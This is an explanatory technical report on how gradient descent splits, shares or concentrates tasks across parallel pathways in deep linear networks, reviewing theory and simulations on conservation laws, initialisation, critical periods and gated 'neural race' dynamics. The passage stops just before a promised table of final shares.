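# How gradient descent divides several tasks among parallel subnetworks

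## What it means to split, share or specialise

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. These are usually set by gradient descent, which starts from random values, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Some networks contain several subnetworks, or pathways, that process the input side by side and combine their results at the end. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, ran on two graphics processors and so had two pathways. One learned largely about colour and the other largely about texture, though nobody had planned that split. The visual system of mammals has a similar arrangement, in which one stream deals mainly with what an object is and another with where it is.

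When such a network learns several tasks at once, each task could be spread over all the pathways, each could have its own pathway, or all the tasks could end up in one. Gradient descent can produce any of these arrangements, and which one it produces depends on details that have little to do with how well the network performs.

### A sum with many right answers

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, write the architecture in its simplest form. Each pathway multiplies the input x by a series of weight matrices, one per layer, and the series amounts to a single matrix Ω. With M pathways the output is

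(Ω₁ + Ω₂ + … + Ω_M) x.

A network like this, with several weight layers and no nonlinear step between them, is a deep linear network. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, because a product of matrices is another matrix. But they change how it learns, in a way that mathematicians can often solve exactly.

Training on several tasks at once usually means adding up their errors. If L_A is the error on task A and L_B is the error on task B, gradient descent reduces L_A + L_B and adjusts any weight that affects both tasks in response to both errors.

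The smallest interesting case has one task and two pathways, which contribute the numbers a and b to the output. If the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². This loss depends only on the total, so it is zero for 0.5 + 0.5, 1 + 0, 3 − 2 and every other pair on the line a + b = 1. All over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than the task requires, likewise have many perfect solutions, and the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, use the standard term "implicit bias of the training procedure" for whatever explains the choice.

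In the two-number case, the slope of the loss is a + b − 1 with respect to both a and b. Every step therefore moves both numbers by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes and the starting point alone determines the split. Training that starts from a = 0, b = 0 ends at a = 0.5, b = 0.5, while training that starts from a = 0.4, b = 0 ends at a = 0.7, b = 0.3. Real pathways are more complicated because each contribution is a product of several weights. Shi and colleagues show that with enough layers, a small head start tends to grow until one pathway carries nearly everything.

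### Two questions, four outcomes

The literature tends to run two questions together. Does one pathway carry the whole of a task, or do several pathways each carry part of it? And does a given pathway serve one task, or several? Keeping them apart takes two pairs of words. A task is *concentrated* if one pathway carries all of it and *divided* if several do. A pathway is *dedicated* if it serves a single task and *shared* if it serves more than one. For two tasks, A and B, the combinations look like this:

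| | Dedicated pathways | Shared pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated tasks** | Pathway 1 carries A; pathway 2 carries B | Pathway 1 carries both A and B; pathway 2 contributes nothing |
| **Divided tasks** | Pathways 1 and 2 carry A; pathways 3 and 4 carry B | Pathways 1 and 2 each carry part of A and part of B |

These are pure cases. A trained network may well put nine tenths of a task in one pathway and spread the rest across the others, or split one task among several pathways and concentrate another in just one.

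Task specialisation, in which each task has a pathway to itself, is the top left cell. It requires both concentrated tasks and dedicated pathways, so evidence of concentration alone is not enough to show specialisation. Shi and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this. They describe "specialized and specific pathways" in their abstract, but concede in their discussion that each feature's tendency to concentrate does not imply that different features will concentrate in different pathways. The concession is correct and important. If two tasks each settle in one of two identical pathways, independently and with even odds, they will settle in the same one half the time. And if every task is concentrated and there are more tasks than pathways, some pathway must serve several tasks.

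The word "shared" has two meanings in these papers. Shi and colleagues call a feature shared when it is spread over several pathways, which is the sense of "divided" above. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, call a representation shared when many tasks run through the same pathway. A network that puts every task into a single pathway is therefore as shared as possible by the second definition and not shared at all by the first. Kim and Lee use the first meaning when they conclude that large training steps favour shared representations. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen also find a bias towards shared representations, but they use the second meaning, so the two findings do not confirm each other.

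### Modes

A task is often too coarse a unit for the mathematics, so theorists work with modes instead. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates these with a network that receives the name of a living thing (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to produce its properties. The two animals can move and the two plants cannot. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

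One could store all this as a list of facts, but the facts overlap. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, breaks the table of associations into independent patterns, and each pattern is a mode. A mode pairs a direction among the inputs with a direction among the outputs. In the animal–plant mode, the canary and the salmon have positive values on the input side and the oak and the rose have negative ones. On the output side, moving has a positive value and having roots a negative one. Other modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. Written out, the matrix of input-output correlations is

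s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each v is an input pattern, each u is an output pattern, and s is the mode's singular value, or strength. The animal–plant mode has a larger singular value than the finer distinctions because it accounts for more of the data.

Modes are useful because, under suitable conditions, a deep linear network learns each one separately, as if the others were absent. The usual conditions are uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. For a network with parallel pathways, this turns the problem into many copies of the two-number problem, except that the pathways' contributions to a mode of strength s must add up to s instead of 1. Kim and Lee write the whole loss as a sum over modes of half the squared difference between the pathways' total and the target strength. Their version requires every pathway's weights to line up with the modes from the start, which is a common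 simplification.

However, the sum is over modes rather than tasks, and a task may consist of several modes. If each mode concentrates in a different pathway, the task is divided even though none of its modes is. Two tasks can also depend on the same mode. For example, deciding whether something moves and deciding whether it has roots both depend on the distinction between animals and plants. A network could learn that distinction once and use it for both tasks, or learn it twice in separate pathways. A theorem about how modes divide therefore applies to tasks only once we specify which modes each task uses.

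### Steps, gates and starting weights

Much of the theory describes gradient flow, the idealised limit in which the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small. The weights then follow a smooth curve given by differential equations. Actual training takes finite steps, and whether the difference matters depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

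They explain its importance with a bowl-shaped loss. If the curvature is c and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. Take a curvature of 20. A step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weights overshoot the bottom every time but land closer to it. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, and the swings grow without end. The dividing line is a curvature of 2/η, and plain gradient descent cannot settle at a solution sharper than that. Two ways of splitting a mode can have the same loss and different sharpness, at least in pathways of more than two layers. Step size can then exclude a solution that the loss alone would permit. ("Sharpness" has other meanings elsewhere, often connected with how well a network handles new data. Cohen and colleagues claim no such connection for theirs.)

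A gate is a switch that turns a pathway on or off for a particular input or task. *The Neural Race Reduction* fixes the gates in advance and treats them as part of the training data. In other systems, a second network learns to set them. Gates let linear pathways compute functions that no purely linear network can, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with four linear pathways can compute it if a different gate opens for each of the four possible combinations of inputs.

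Besides giving one pathway a head start, starting weights affect how much a network's features change during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for cases where a network behaves throughout training like a linear approximation around its initial weights. Large initial weights commonly cause this. The random initial features are already good enough to solve the task, so they barely change, and training mostly learns how to combine them. In the opposite case, the rich regime, the features themselves develop. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues point out in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) that a network with small initial weights can still be lazy if some layers start with much larger weights than others. In a lazy network, differences between pathways may be left over from the random start and have little to do with the tasks.

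### What a lesion reveals

Outside the solvable models, researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which pathway does what. The obvious test is lesioning, which comes from neurology. Researchers disable part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero, and check which tasks it then performs worse.

In the two-number example, silencing a pathway works well as a measure of its contribution, because the pathways add and the output falls by the amount the silenced pathway contributed. If the split is 1 + 0, silencing the first pathway drops the output from 1 to 0 and silencing the second changes nothing. If the split is 0.5 + 0.5, silencing either one leaves 0.5.

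Lesions can mislead when the researcher measures success instead of the raw output. Suppose an answer counts as correct whenever the output exceeds 0.4, and two pathways contribute 0.5 each. The network still answers correctly after losing either pathway, because the other still supplies 0.5. Lesioning each one separately would suggest that neither matters for the task, even though silencing both would destroy performance. The same thing would happen if a gate opened a spare pathway whenever the main one fell silent. A damaging lesion therefore shows that the network in its present state relies on the silenced part, but a harmless lesion is much weaker evidence that the part is unimportant. Researchers who suspect a backup have to silence pathways in combination or measure their contributions directly.

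In a split of 1 + 0, the second pathway contributes nothing, but it may still contain most of what the task requires, with only its last layer set to zero. It is then unclear whether that pathway "does" the task. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, faced a similar question with two connected subnetworks, each of which received an image of a handwritten digit. Testing a subnetwork alone on a subtask required some retraining, which alters what is being tested. When they retrained the whole output layer, even a subnetwork with random internal weights did very well, so a high score did not show that a subnetwork had learned the subtask. They therefore forced the signal through a bottleneck of five neurons before retraining, and added two other measures, one based on which weights a subtask needs and one on correlations in activity. They considered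 none of the three fully satisfactory alone, but all three broadly agreed.

### No cost

The outcomes in the table all remain possible only if nothing besides the error favours one of them. "No cost" means that the loss has no sparsity penalty (a term that penalises non-zero weights or active units), that the number of active pathways is not limited, and that no routing rule assigns each input to a chosen few. Under these conditions, 0.5 + 0.5 and 1 + 0 are equally good. Adding a small penalty for each active pathway makes 1 + 0 strictly better.

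The idea that a free choice leads to division is old. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues considered a system that blends the outputs of several "expert" networks and measures the error of the blend. Each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one alters the training signal for all. They wrote that this tends to produce solutions in which many experts work on every case. One remedy was to add a penalty that favours a single active expert, but they preferred to change the error so that each expert has to produce the whole answer. For example, suppose two experts with equal shares output 2 and 0, and the target is 1. The blend has no error, but under the new rule each expert is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1.

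Jacobs and colleagues used a refined form of that rule and a learned gate to train groups of four or eight experts to tell vowels apart. In every simulation, only two or three experts stayed active. This is good evidence that a different error function can reduce the number of active experts. It is weaker evidence for the claim about blending, which they argued from the form of the error, because their simulations compared the new system with ordinary single networks, not with blended experts.

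The networks in *The Neural Race Reduction* are a borderline case. Their fixed gates control which pathways can respond to a given task, which is a kind of routing rule. But the loss doesn't penalize leaving many pathways open, so where shared and dedicated pathways are both available, gradient descent still determines which of them the network uses.

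## Theory: identical pathways trained in small steps

When a loss has many perfect solutions and no penalty favors one over another, how identical pathways divide a mode depends on their starting weights and number of layers. For very small training steps, this dependence is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A quantity that stays constant

Take one mode of strength s and two pathways with L layers each. Assume every layer in a pathway multiplies this mode by the same number, a. (Here a is the weight of a single layer, rather than a pathway's whole contribution as in the earlier two-number example.) The pathway then contributes σ = a^L, and the loss is ½(σ₁ + σ₂ − s)².

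Gradient flow changes a weight faster the more that weight affects the loss. Nudging one layer weight in pathway 1 changes σ₁ by a₁^(L−1) times the nudge for small a nudge, because the signal also passes through the other L − 1 layers. Each layer weight therefore grows at the rate a₁^(L−1) (s − σ₁ − σ₂). All L layers grow together, so the pathway's contribution grows at the rate

dσ₁/dt = L σ₁^(2−2/L) (s − σ₁ − σ₂).

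Pathway 2 follows the same equation with σ₂ in the first factor. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) give the single-pathway version in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* and trace it to a 2013 paper by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. The factor L σ^(2−2/L) also appears in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), which compares modes within one deep network and finds that depth speeds up the strong ones and slows the weak ones. With parallel pathways, the same factor speeds up one copy of a mode relative to another copy of the same mode.

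The last bracket in the equation is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. If both start small and positive, both grow until the error is gone, so the weaker pathway ends up smaller without ever shrinking. The final split therefore depends on how σ^(2−2/L) differs between the two while they grow.

With one layer, the exponent is 0. Both pathways grow at the same speed and the difference between them stays constant, as it did in the two-number example. With two layers, the exponent is 1. Each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, so both grow by the same percentage and the ratio σ₁/σ₂ stays constant. With more than two layers, the exponent is above 1, and the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage than the weaker one. The ratio now increases, and the constant quantity is

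σ₁^(2/L−1) − σ₂^(2/L−1).

Each term shrinks as its pathway grows because 2/L − 1 is negative here. Differentiating shows that both terms shrink at the same rate, (L − 2)(s − σ₁ − σ₂), so the gap between them stays constant. With more than two pathways, the same law holds for every pair.

Kim and Lee give the ratio of the two growth rates as (σ₁/σ₂)^(L−1). That exponent is correct for the layer weights a, but for the strengths it should be 2 − 2/L, which is always below 2. For a pathway of 20 layers, the exponent is 1.9 instead of 19, so an early lead grows much more slowly than it would under the printed formula. The conservation law holds only under gradient flow, and large training steps can break it and move strength back towards the weaker pathway.

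### A head start of ten per cent

The table gives the final shares for two starts in which one pathway is ten per cent ahead of the other and the target strength is 1. The figures are this report's own calculation from the conservation law.

| Layers per pathway | Starting from 0.011 and 0.010 | Starting from 0.0011 and 0.0010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 2 | 52/48 | 52/48 |
| 3 | 59/41 | 67/33 |
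| 4 | 65/35 | 85/15 |
| 20 | 87/13 | 98/2 |

With four layers, the exponent 2/L − 1 is −½, so the constant quantity is a difference between values of 1/√σ. For the larger start, these values are 9.53 and 10, a gap of 0.47. Both then fall by about 8.3, to 1.24 and 1.70. Growth stops there because the corresponding strengths, 0.65 and 0.35, add up to 1.

With the smaller start, the values begin at 30.2 and 31.6, so the gap is now 1.47. Because this gap cannot close, the result is much more lopsided by the time both values are small. The pathways have further to grow, and the stronger one keeps increasing its percentage lead as they do.

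The final split depends only on the ratio of the starting strengths to the target. Making the mode ten times stronger therefore has the same effect as making the starting strengths ten times smaller. For example, with four layers, a mode of strength 10 that starts from 0.011 and 0.010 also ends with an 85/15 split. If all the modes in a network start with similar strengths and similar percentage leads, the strong ones should end up more concentrated than the weak ones.

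As the number of layers grows without limit, the constant quantity becomes the difference between the two pathways' values of 1/σ. Even then, starting at 0.011 and 0.010 leads to a split of only about 90/10. A split closer to 100/0 requires smaller starting values or a bigger initial lead. If the two pathways start exactly equal, they stay equal at any depth.

"Winner-takes-all", Kim and Lee's term for the result of small-step training, is therefore the extreme end of a range. Their simulation came close to it. They used two 20-layer pathways with a target strength of 1 and slightly different starting scales. With small steps, the stronger pathway ended up with nearly the whole mode while the other stayed near zero.

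### Random starting weights in wide networks

In practice, the head start assumed in the worked example usually comes from random starting weights. Shi and colleagues analyse this case. Their theory assumes a squared-error loss, very small steps, very wide hidden layers, and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, and their spread is smaller for wider layers.

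Width simplifies the problem because a wide random layer almost exactly preserves the angles between its inputs, and so passes on different modes without mixing them. After a suitable change of coordinates, every layer except the last starts with strength q = 1 for every mode. The last layer's strength, p, starts close to 0 because that layer has to produce particular output patterns, and random weights barely overlap with any given pattern.

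A pathway's contribution to a mode is then p q^(L−1). Under gradient flow, q² − p² keeps its starting value of 1, so p determines everything else. It grows at the rate

(1 + p²)^((L−1)/2) × (the remaining error).

In an infinitely wide network, p starts at exactly 0 in every pathway. Identical pathways then follow the same equation from the same point and divide every mode equally, however deep they are.

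In a network of finite width, p happens to start slightly higher in one pathway than in another. This lead grows because the first factor in the growth rate increases with p, much more steeply in deep pathways. At p = 0.3, the factor is 1.04 with two layers and 1.68 with thirteen. Shi and colleagues call the result spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the equations are the same for every pathway but small random differences at the start lead to an unequal outcome.

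The hidden layers must therefore be wide enough for the approximation to hold, but not so wide that the random differences between pathways become negligible. For strong modes and very deep pathways, Shi and colleagues derive the same law as the deep limit of the worked example, in which the difference between the values of 1/σ stays constant. They get complete concentration by letting that constant go to infinity, but infinite width makes it zero. Their abstract describes concentration as typical of deep pathways with large hidden layers, which is reasonable for the networks they simulated but not true of every wide, deep network.

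### Why a smaller start can have opposite effects

Shi and colleagues also plotted how two pathways divide a mode of strength 10, using 100 random starts at each of four depths from 2 to 13 layers. As expected, the divisions became more lopsided with depth. They also became more lopsided with larger random starting values, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table above.

The two findings are compatible because they assume different initial weights. In the worked example, every layer starts with small weights. From the first step, a pathway's growth depends on its current strength, so a ten per cent lead widens, and smaller initial weights give it more time to do so.

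In Shi and colleagues' theory, only the last layer starts near zero, and the earlier layers already have full strength. While p is small, the factor (1 + p²)^((L−1)/2) is close to 1 in every pathway, so all the pathways grow at nearly the same speed, much as in the one-layer case. The difference between their values of p is preserved, but the percentage lead shrinks as p grows. If one pathway starts 0.01 ahead, it is still only about 0.01 ahead when p becomes large enough to affect the growth rate. By then 0.01 is a trivial lead, although a lead of 0.1 would still matter.

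Three layers make a convenient example, since the conserved quantity is then the difference between the values of arctan p. For a mode of strength 10, starting values of 0.1 and 0 lead to a split of about 63/37, while 0.01 and 0 lead to about 51/49. (These figures are also an original calculation.)

Whether small starting weights favour concentration or division therefore depends on what is shrunk. Shrinking every layer while keeping the same percentage lead favours concentration in pathways of more than two layers, but shrinking only the random differences in the last layer favours equal division.

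### What the simulations found

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on networks with two pathways of 1,000 hidden units each. They used a step size of 0.01 and drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Because this standard deviation did not shrink with width, they expected larger effective fluctuations than their theory assumes, and therefore stronger symmetry breaking.

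The task was to learn which of 15 properties belonged to each of eight items. The items formed a tree. All eight shared one property, and each half of the tree, each pair of neighbouring items and each single item had a property of its own. The resulting table of associations has eight modes, with strengths of about 3.9, 2.6, 1.7 (twice) and 1 (four times).

With two weight layers, the pathways divided the modes roughly evenly. With three and four layers, the division was visibly unequal, and with seven, each of the strongest modes was mostly in one pathway. The concentration was clearest for the strongest modes, as the conservation law predicts when all modes start at comparable strengths.

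Shi and colleagues then trained the seven-layer network from two different sets of random starting weights. Strong modes again concentrated, but not always in the same pathway. This fits the idea that which pathway gets ahead depends on chance, separately for each mode.

The theory applies only to linear networks, so Shi and colleagues repeated the simulations at all four depths with two common nonlinearities, ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and tanh (which squeezes values to between −1 and 1). They found the same general trend, with longer training. Kim and Lee also found that small steps concentrated a mode in one pathway of a three-layer tanh network.

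These results support the direction of the predicted effect better than its size. Shi and colleagues show individual training runs and compare only two random seeds. They don't report how lopsided the division is on average, or how often a strong mode remains divided at seven layers. They also use one small, simple task in which every input is a single item. The results give little basis for estimating what a large network would do with realistic data. The training length is also slightly unclear, because the text gives 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) but the plots for the deepest networks run to 20,000.

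### Holding one pathway back

If a random lead can decide the outcome, a deliberately created lead should too. Kleinman and colleagues tested this by temporarily preventing one of two pathways from learning. They based the experiment on a classic finding that a kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye. Biologists call this early window a critical period and usually explain it by chemical changes that make the ageing brain less adaptable, but those changes don't occur in a deep linear network.

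Kleinman and colleagues used the same eight-item tree, two pathways of four layers and 100 units per layer. They froze the weights in pathway B for 150 epochs and then let it learn normally. While frozen, B still added its existing output to the total, so pathway A had to supply only what was missing. The effect depended on when the freeze began:

| Start of the freeze | Final division |
|---|---|
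| Epoch 0 | Pathway A carried every mode |
| Epoch 400 | The pathways shared the four strongest modes equally, and the freeze affected only the four weakest |
| Epoch 750 | The pathways shared every mode equally |

The network learns strong modes faster than weak ones. By epoch 400 it had already learned the four strongest, so pathway A had no error left to correct in them while B was frozen. It had not yet learned the four weakest, so A could get ahead of B on those. By epoch 750, A could no longer get ahead on any mode.

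The conservation law shows why an early interruption does so much damage. Suppose both pathways start at 0.01 for a mode of strength 1, and B stays frozen until A has grown to 0.1. After B's release, the constant quantity reflects a tenfold lead. The law then gives a final split of 91/9 with two layers and 98/2 with four, although 90 per cent of the mode was still available when B rejoined. (The calculation is again original.)

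Depth had a similar effect in Kleinman and colleagues' numerical solutions of the equations. They froze one pathway for a fixed time, using pathways of 2 to 13 layers. An early freeze shifted more of the mode to the other pathway as depth increased, while a late freeze had a negligible effect. In these tests only the last layer started near zero, as in Shi and colleagues' work. Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern at depths of two to four when every layer started small, so the importance of an early lead doesn't depend on which of the two starts is used.

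A further experiment shows that the pathways compete for each mode separately. Kleinman and colleagues froze pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway A from carrying the second-strongest mode. Once unfrozen, B learned only that mode. In 1972 the biologist R. W. Guillery found a similar effect in animals. When he damaged a small region in the open eye, the eye that had been closed took over only the corresponding part of the visual field.

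Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on depth and on the structure of the data. Their own results are evidence that critical periods also depend on the starting weights. In their runs with a late freeze, four-layer pathways divided every mode equally, whereas Shi and colleagues had found unequal division at the same depth. This is probably because Kleinman and colleagues gave both pathways the same starting strengths apart from a little noise, which left almost no initial difference for depth to amplify.

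They also ran three-layer networks with tanh and ReLU. The timing of the freeze mattered in much the same way, except that in the ReLU network a freeze in the middle of training slightly changed the division of modes that were already partly learned.

### Unequal layers inside a pathway

When the two layers of each pathway start with equal weights, the ratio of the pathways' strengths never changes, so two-layer pathways can't concentrate a mode by themselves. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) drops this condition and finds that one pathway can then dominate.

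They study a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron forms a two-layer pathway with its incoming and outgoing weights. They use "specialisation" to mean that one neuron accounts for a feature while the other stays inactive, which is called "concentration" here.

The central quantity is the imbalance λ, which is the square of a neuron's outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. Gradient flow keeps λ constant for each neuron. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the incoming weights line up with the mode early in training, the neuron's contribution σ grows at the rate

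√(λ² + 4σ²) × (the remaining error).

When λ is 0, the square root equals 2σ and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-layer case. In that case, a neuron with a tiny contribution grows very slowly at first. When λ is large, the neuron grows quickly even if its contribution starts near zero. A neuron with a large outgoing weight can therefore fit much of the data before a more balanced neuron has grown much.

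Jarvis and colleagues describe this using two times for each pathway. The escaping time is when the pathway's contribution first exceeds a small threshold, and the hitting time is when it comes within a small distance of its final value. If the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower one's escaping time, the faster pathway does essentially all the learning. The two times depend on each other because the faster pathway's learning reduces the remaining error, which further delays the slower pathway. Jarvis and colleagues therefore had to compute part of the solution numerically.

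Jarvis and colleagues considered a grid of imbalances, using only neurons whose outgoing weights were larger than their incoming ones. The network became more likely to concentrate the mode as the faster neuron's imbalance increased, and less likely as the slower neuron's did. They describe a clear phase transition between the two outcomes.

Some of that clarity probably comes from using a threshold. If both neurons start with incoming weights close to zero, the growth equation implies that their final contributions have the same ratio as their imbalances, whatever the mode strength (this too is an original calculation). Imbalances of 1 and 0.1 give a 91/9 split, while 1 and 0.5 give 67/33. The division changes gradually, and when it counts as specialisation depends on how small a contribution has to be before one ignores it.

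The effect also occurs in nonlinear networks. Jarvis and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons to imitate a fixed network with one, so a single neuron was enough for the task. They varied the overall size of the starting weights and the difference between the two outgoing weights. That difference had the strongest influence on whether the network specialised, using one neuron, or used both. This held for ReLU and for a sigmoidal, or S-shaped, nonlinearity. Goldt and colleagues had earlier attributed the outcome to the nonlinearity, with sigmoidal networks specialising and ReLU networks not. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not.

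Jarvis and colleagues also looked for the effect in larger networks, including an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) with 2,048 hidden units. Its inputs were 16-number summaries of handwritten digits. Over ten runs, when the outgoing weights started larger than the incoming ones, each hidden unit responded to far fewer digits, even though the loss contained no sparsity penalty. When the researchers added such a penalty, the imbalance made no difference. The result without the penalty shows that starting weights alone can reduce the number of active units, but showing that each mode had moved into a single pathway would require measuring the pathways' contributions separately.

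In their other large experiment, they trained an image model called a β-VAE on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with small starting weights in the early layers and large ones in the readout. Over four random seeds, this improved a score for how well separate internal dimensions captured separate properties of the picture, such as colour or shape. But the loss of a β-VAE already includes a term that encourages this kind of separation. The starting weights added to that effect, so the result is weaker evidence about training without such a term.

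Whether one neuron carries a task or several share it can affect how well the network learns a later task, even if performance on the first is identical. Jarvis and colleagues trained their two-neuron network on one task and then a second, using elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for the earlier task. When one neuron carried the first task, the method could protect that neuron and leave the other free, and the network performed well on both tasks over a range of penalty strengths. When both neurons carried the first task, both appeared equally important, so a strong penalty prevented the network from learning the second task and a weak one let it forget the first.

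## Theory: when several tasks share a pathway

Identical pathways compete for each mode separately. Most tasks consist of several modes, so training can concentrate each mode in a single pathway and still spread a task's modes across several pathways.

### From modes to tasks

Take two tasks with three modes each. Suppose that each of the six modes concentrates in one of two identical pathways, independently and with even odds. Of the 64 equally likely arrangements, only two put all of task A in one pathway and all of task B in the other. The chance of clean task specialisation is therefore 1/32. The chance that all six modes end up in the same pathway is also 1/32. In the other 15/16 of cases, at least one task is divided. With ten modes per task, the chance of clean specialisation falls to about one in 500,000. (These odds are original calculations.)

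Independence is an assumption, and Shi and colleagues' two runs are too few to establish it. It fails if one pathway happens to start with larger weights throughout. That pathway then has a head start on every mode, so both tasks will tend to end up in it rather than in separate pathways. The equations for identical pathways don't depend on which task a mode belongs to, so nothing in them sorts task A's modes into one pathway and task B's into another.

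### Tasks that depend on the same input

The odds also assume that the two tasks have separate modes, which is often false. Lampinen and Ganguli's *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) studies a linear network that learns two tasks from the same inputs, with a separate set of output units, or head, for each task. It proves that how much one task helps the other depends on the strengths of the modes, the noise in the data and the overlap between the tasks' input directions. The output patterns don't matter, because patterns on different heads can't overlap.

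The same set-up shows what happens to the modes. Suppose both tasks depend on one input direction v with equal strength s, and their output patterns are u_A and u_B. Stacking the two heads gives the matrix

s (u_A ; u_B) vᵀ = √2 s × [(u_A ; u_B)/√2] vᵀ.

The bracket on the right has length one, as a singular vector must, so the data contain a single mode of strength √2 s. (This is an original calculation.) A pathway that learns this mode produces the answers to both tasks in a fixed proportion, so gradient descent from small, aligned weights can't separate the two tasks. If the mode concentrates in one pathway, both tasks end up there, and if it divides among several, both tasks divide in the same ratio.

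The merged mode is 41 per cent stronger than either task alone, so the network learns it sooner. When the pathways are deep, the extra strength also concentrates the mode slightly more in one of them. In the earlier four-layer example, which started from 0.011 and 0.010, the extra strength changes the final split from 65/35 to 68/32.

Suppose the two input directions partly overlap, and let q be the cosine of the angle between them. The combined data have modes of strength s√(1 + q) and s√(1 − q), which for q = 0.5 are 1.22s and 0.71s. The stronger mode responds to the sum of the two input directions and the weaker one to their difference, and each contributes equally to both tasks. If the two modes concentrate in different pathways, each task is split between those pathways. These too are original calculations. When one task is stronger than the other, the modes mix the tasks less evenly.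 When the overlap is slight, the two modes have nearly equal strengths, and the weights take a long time to line up with one mode rather than the other.

Lampinen and Ganguli found that a task too weak to learn against the noise can become learnable when trained alongside a well-aligned task. A task that is already strong usually suffers from joint training unless the alignment is very close.

### How gates change what a pathway learns

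So far, every pathway has received every input. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe and colleagues removed that restriction with gated deep linear networks, in which a gate g multiplies each pathway's signal by a number, usually 0 or 1.

The gates change the learning equations only by changing the data correlations in them. In an ordinary linear network, learning depends on the average of yxᵀ, the correlation between the correct outputs y and the inputs x. In a gated network, pathway p learns from the average of g_p yxᵀ, so examples for which its gate is closed drop out. The correlations among the inputs change in a similar way, and two pathways compete only over examples for which both gates are open. Each pathway therefore learns like a linear network with its own filtered version of the data.

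One of their examples has two input numbers and two contexts. The correct output is the first number in context 1 and the second number in context 2. A single pathway that is always open learns to output the average of the two numbers, which is the best linear compromise but usually wrong. With two pathways and a gate that opens a different one in each context, the first pathway trains only on context 1, where the output is uncorrelated with the second number. It learns weights of 1 and 0, and the other pathway learns 0 and 1. The pathways are certain to specialise by task here because the researchers set the gates to match the contexts.

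When the gates permit more than one solution, Saxe and colleagues predict which one gradient descent will reach by counting the routes from input to output that pass through each weight matrix. The learning signal for a matrix is a sum with one term for each of these routes. Other things being equal, a matrix on more routes receives a larger signal and learns faster.

### Counting routes

The main example has M input domains, which are separate banks of input units, and M output domains. Each task is to take an item presented in one input domain and produce its properties in one output domain, so there are M² possible tasks. An item's properties are the same in every domain. Each input domain has its own first-layer matrix, each output domain has its own last-layer matrix, and a single hidden matrix connects them. The gates open the input and output matrices relevant to the task and always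 leave the hidden matrix open.

Suppose training pairs each input domain with only K of the M output domains. An input matrix then takes part in K of the KM trained tasks, or 1/M of the total. So does an output matrix. The hidden matrix takes part in all of them. For one mode, let B₁ be the strength in an input or output matrix and B₂ the strength in the hidden matrix. Gradient flow conserves the quantity

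M B₁² − B₂².

If all the weights start small, this constant is close to zero and B₂ ends up about √M times as large as B₁. With seven domains on each side, the ratio is about 2.6. The ratio doesn't depend on K, because training on more output domains multiplies the number of routes through every matrix equally. Simulations matched the prediction, particularly for the stronger modes.

The hidden layer also came to represent each item in the same way, whichever input domain it arrived in. This lets the network perform tasks it was never trained on, because an input matrix trained to produce the shared representation works with any output matrix trained to decode it, even if the two were never paired in training. In the seven-domain simulation, training covered 28 of the 49 tasks, and the network generalised perfectly to the other 21.

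### The race between shared and dedicated pathways

The network can also solve the same tasks with no error by giving every combination of input and output domain its own hidden pathway, or by having small groups of tasks share one. Saxe and colleagues compared these schemes by letting P tasks pass through each hidden pathway, where P runs from 1 for no sharing to M² for full sharing. In their equations, the learning signal is proportional to P in the hidden matrices and to √P in the input and output matrices. With ten domains on each side (M = 10), full sharing multiplies the hidden signal by 100 and the other signals by 10.

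They concluded that when several schemes coexist in one network, the most widely shared pathway will win the "neural race", because it removes the error before the others have grown much. They inferred the winner from speeds derived for separate gating schemes, so it's worth working through a case in which shared and dedicated pathways actually compete.

Suppose tasks A and B both need the same mode with strength 1. They share one pathway, and each task also has a dedicated pathway. All three pathways have two layers and start with the same small weight in every layer. While the error is the same on both tasks, the shared pathway receives two equal learning signals and each dedicated pathway receives one. A layer of the shared pathway therefore grows 100-fold in the time a dedicated layer grows 10-fold. If every layer starts at 0.01, the shared layers reach 1 when the dedicated layers have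 reached only 0.1. The shared pathway then contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and each dedicated pathway contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so almost no error remains.

The lead depends on having room to grow, as the final shares for larger starting weights show. (The figures are original calculations.)

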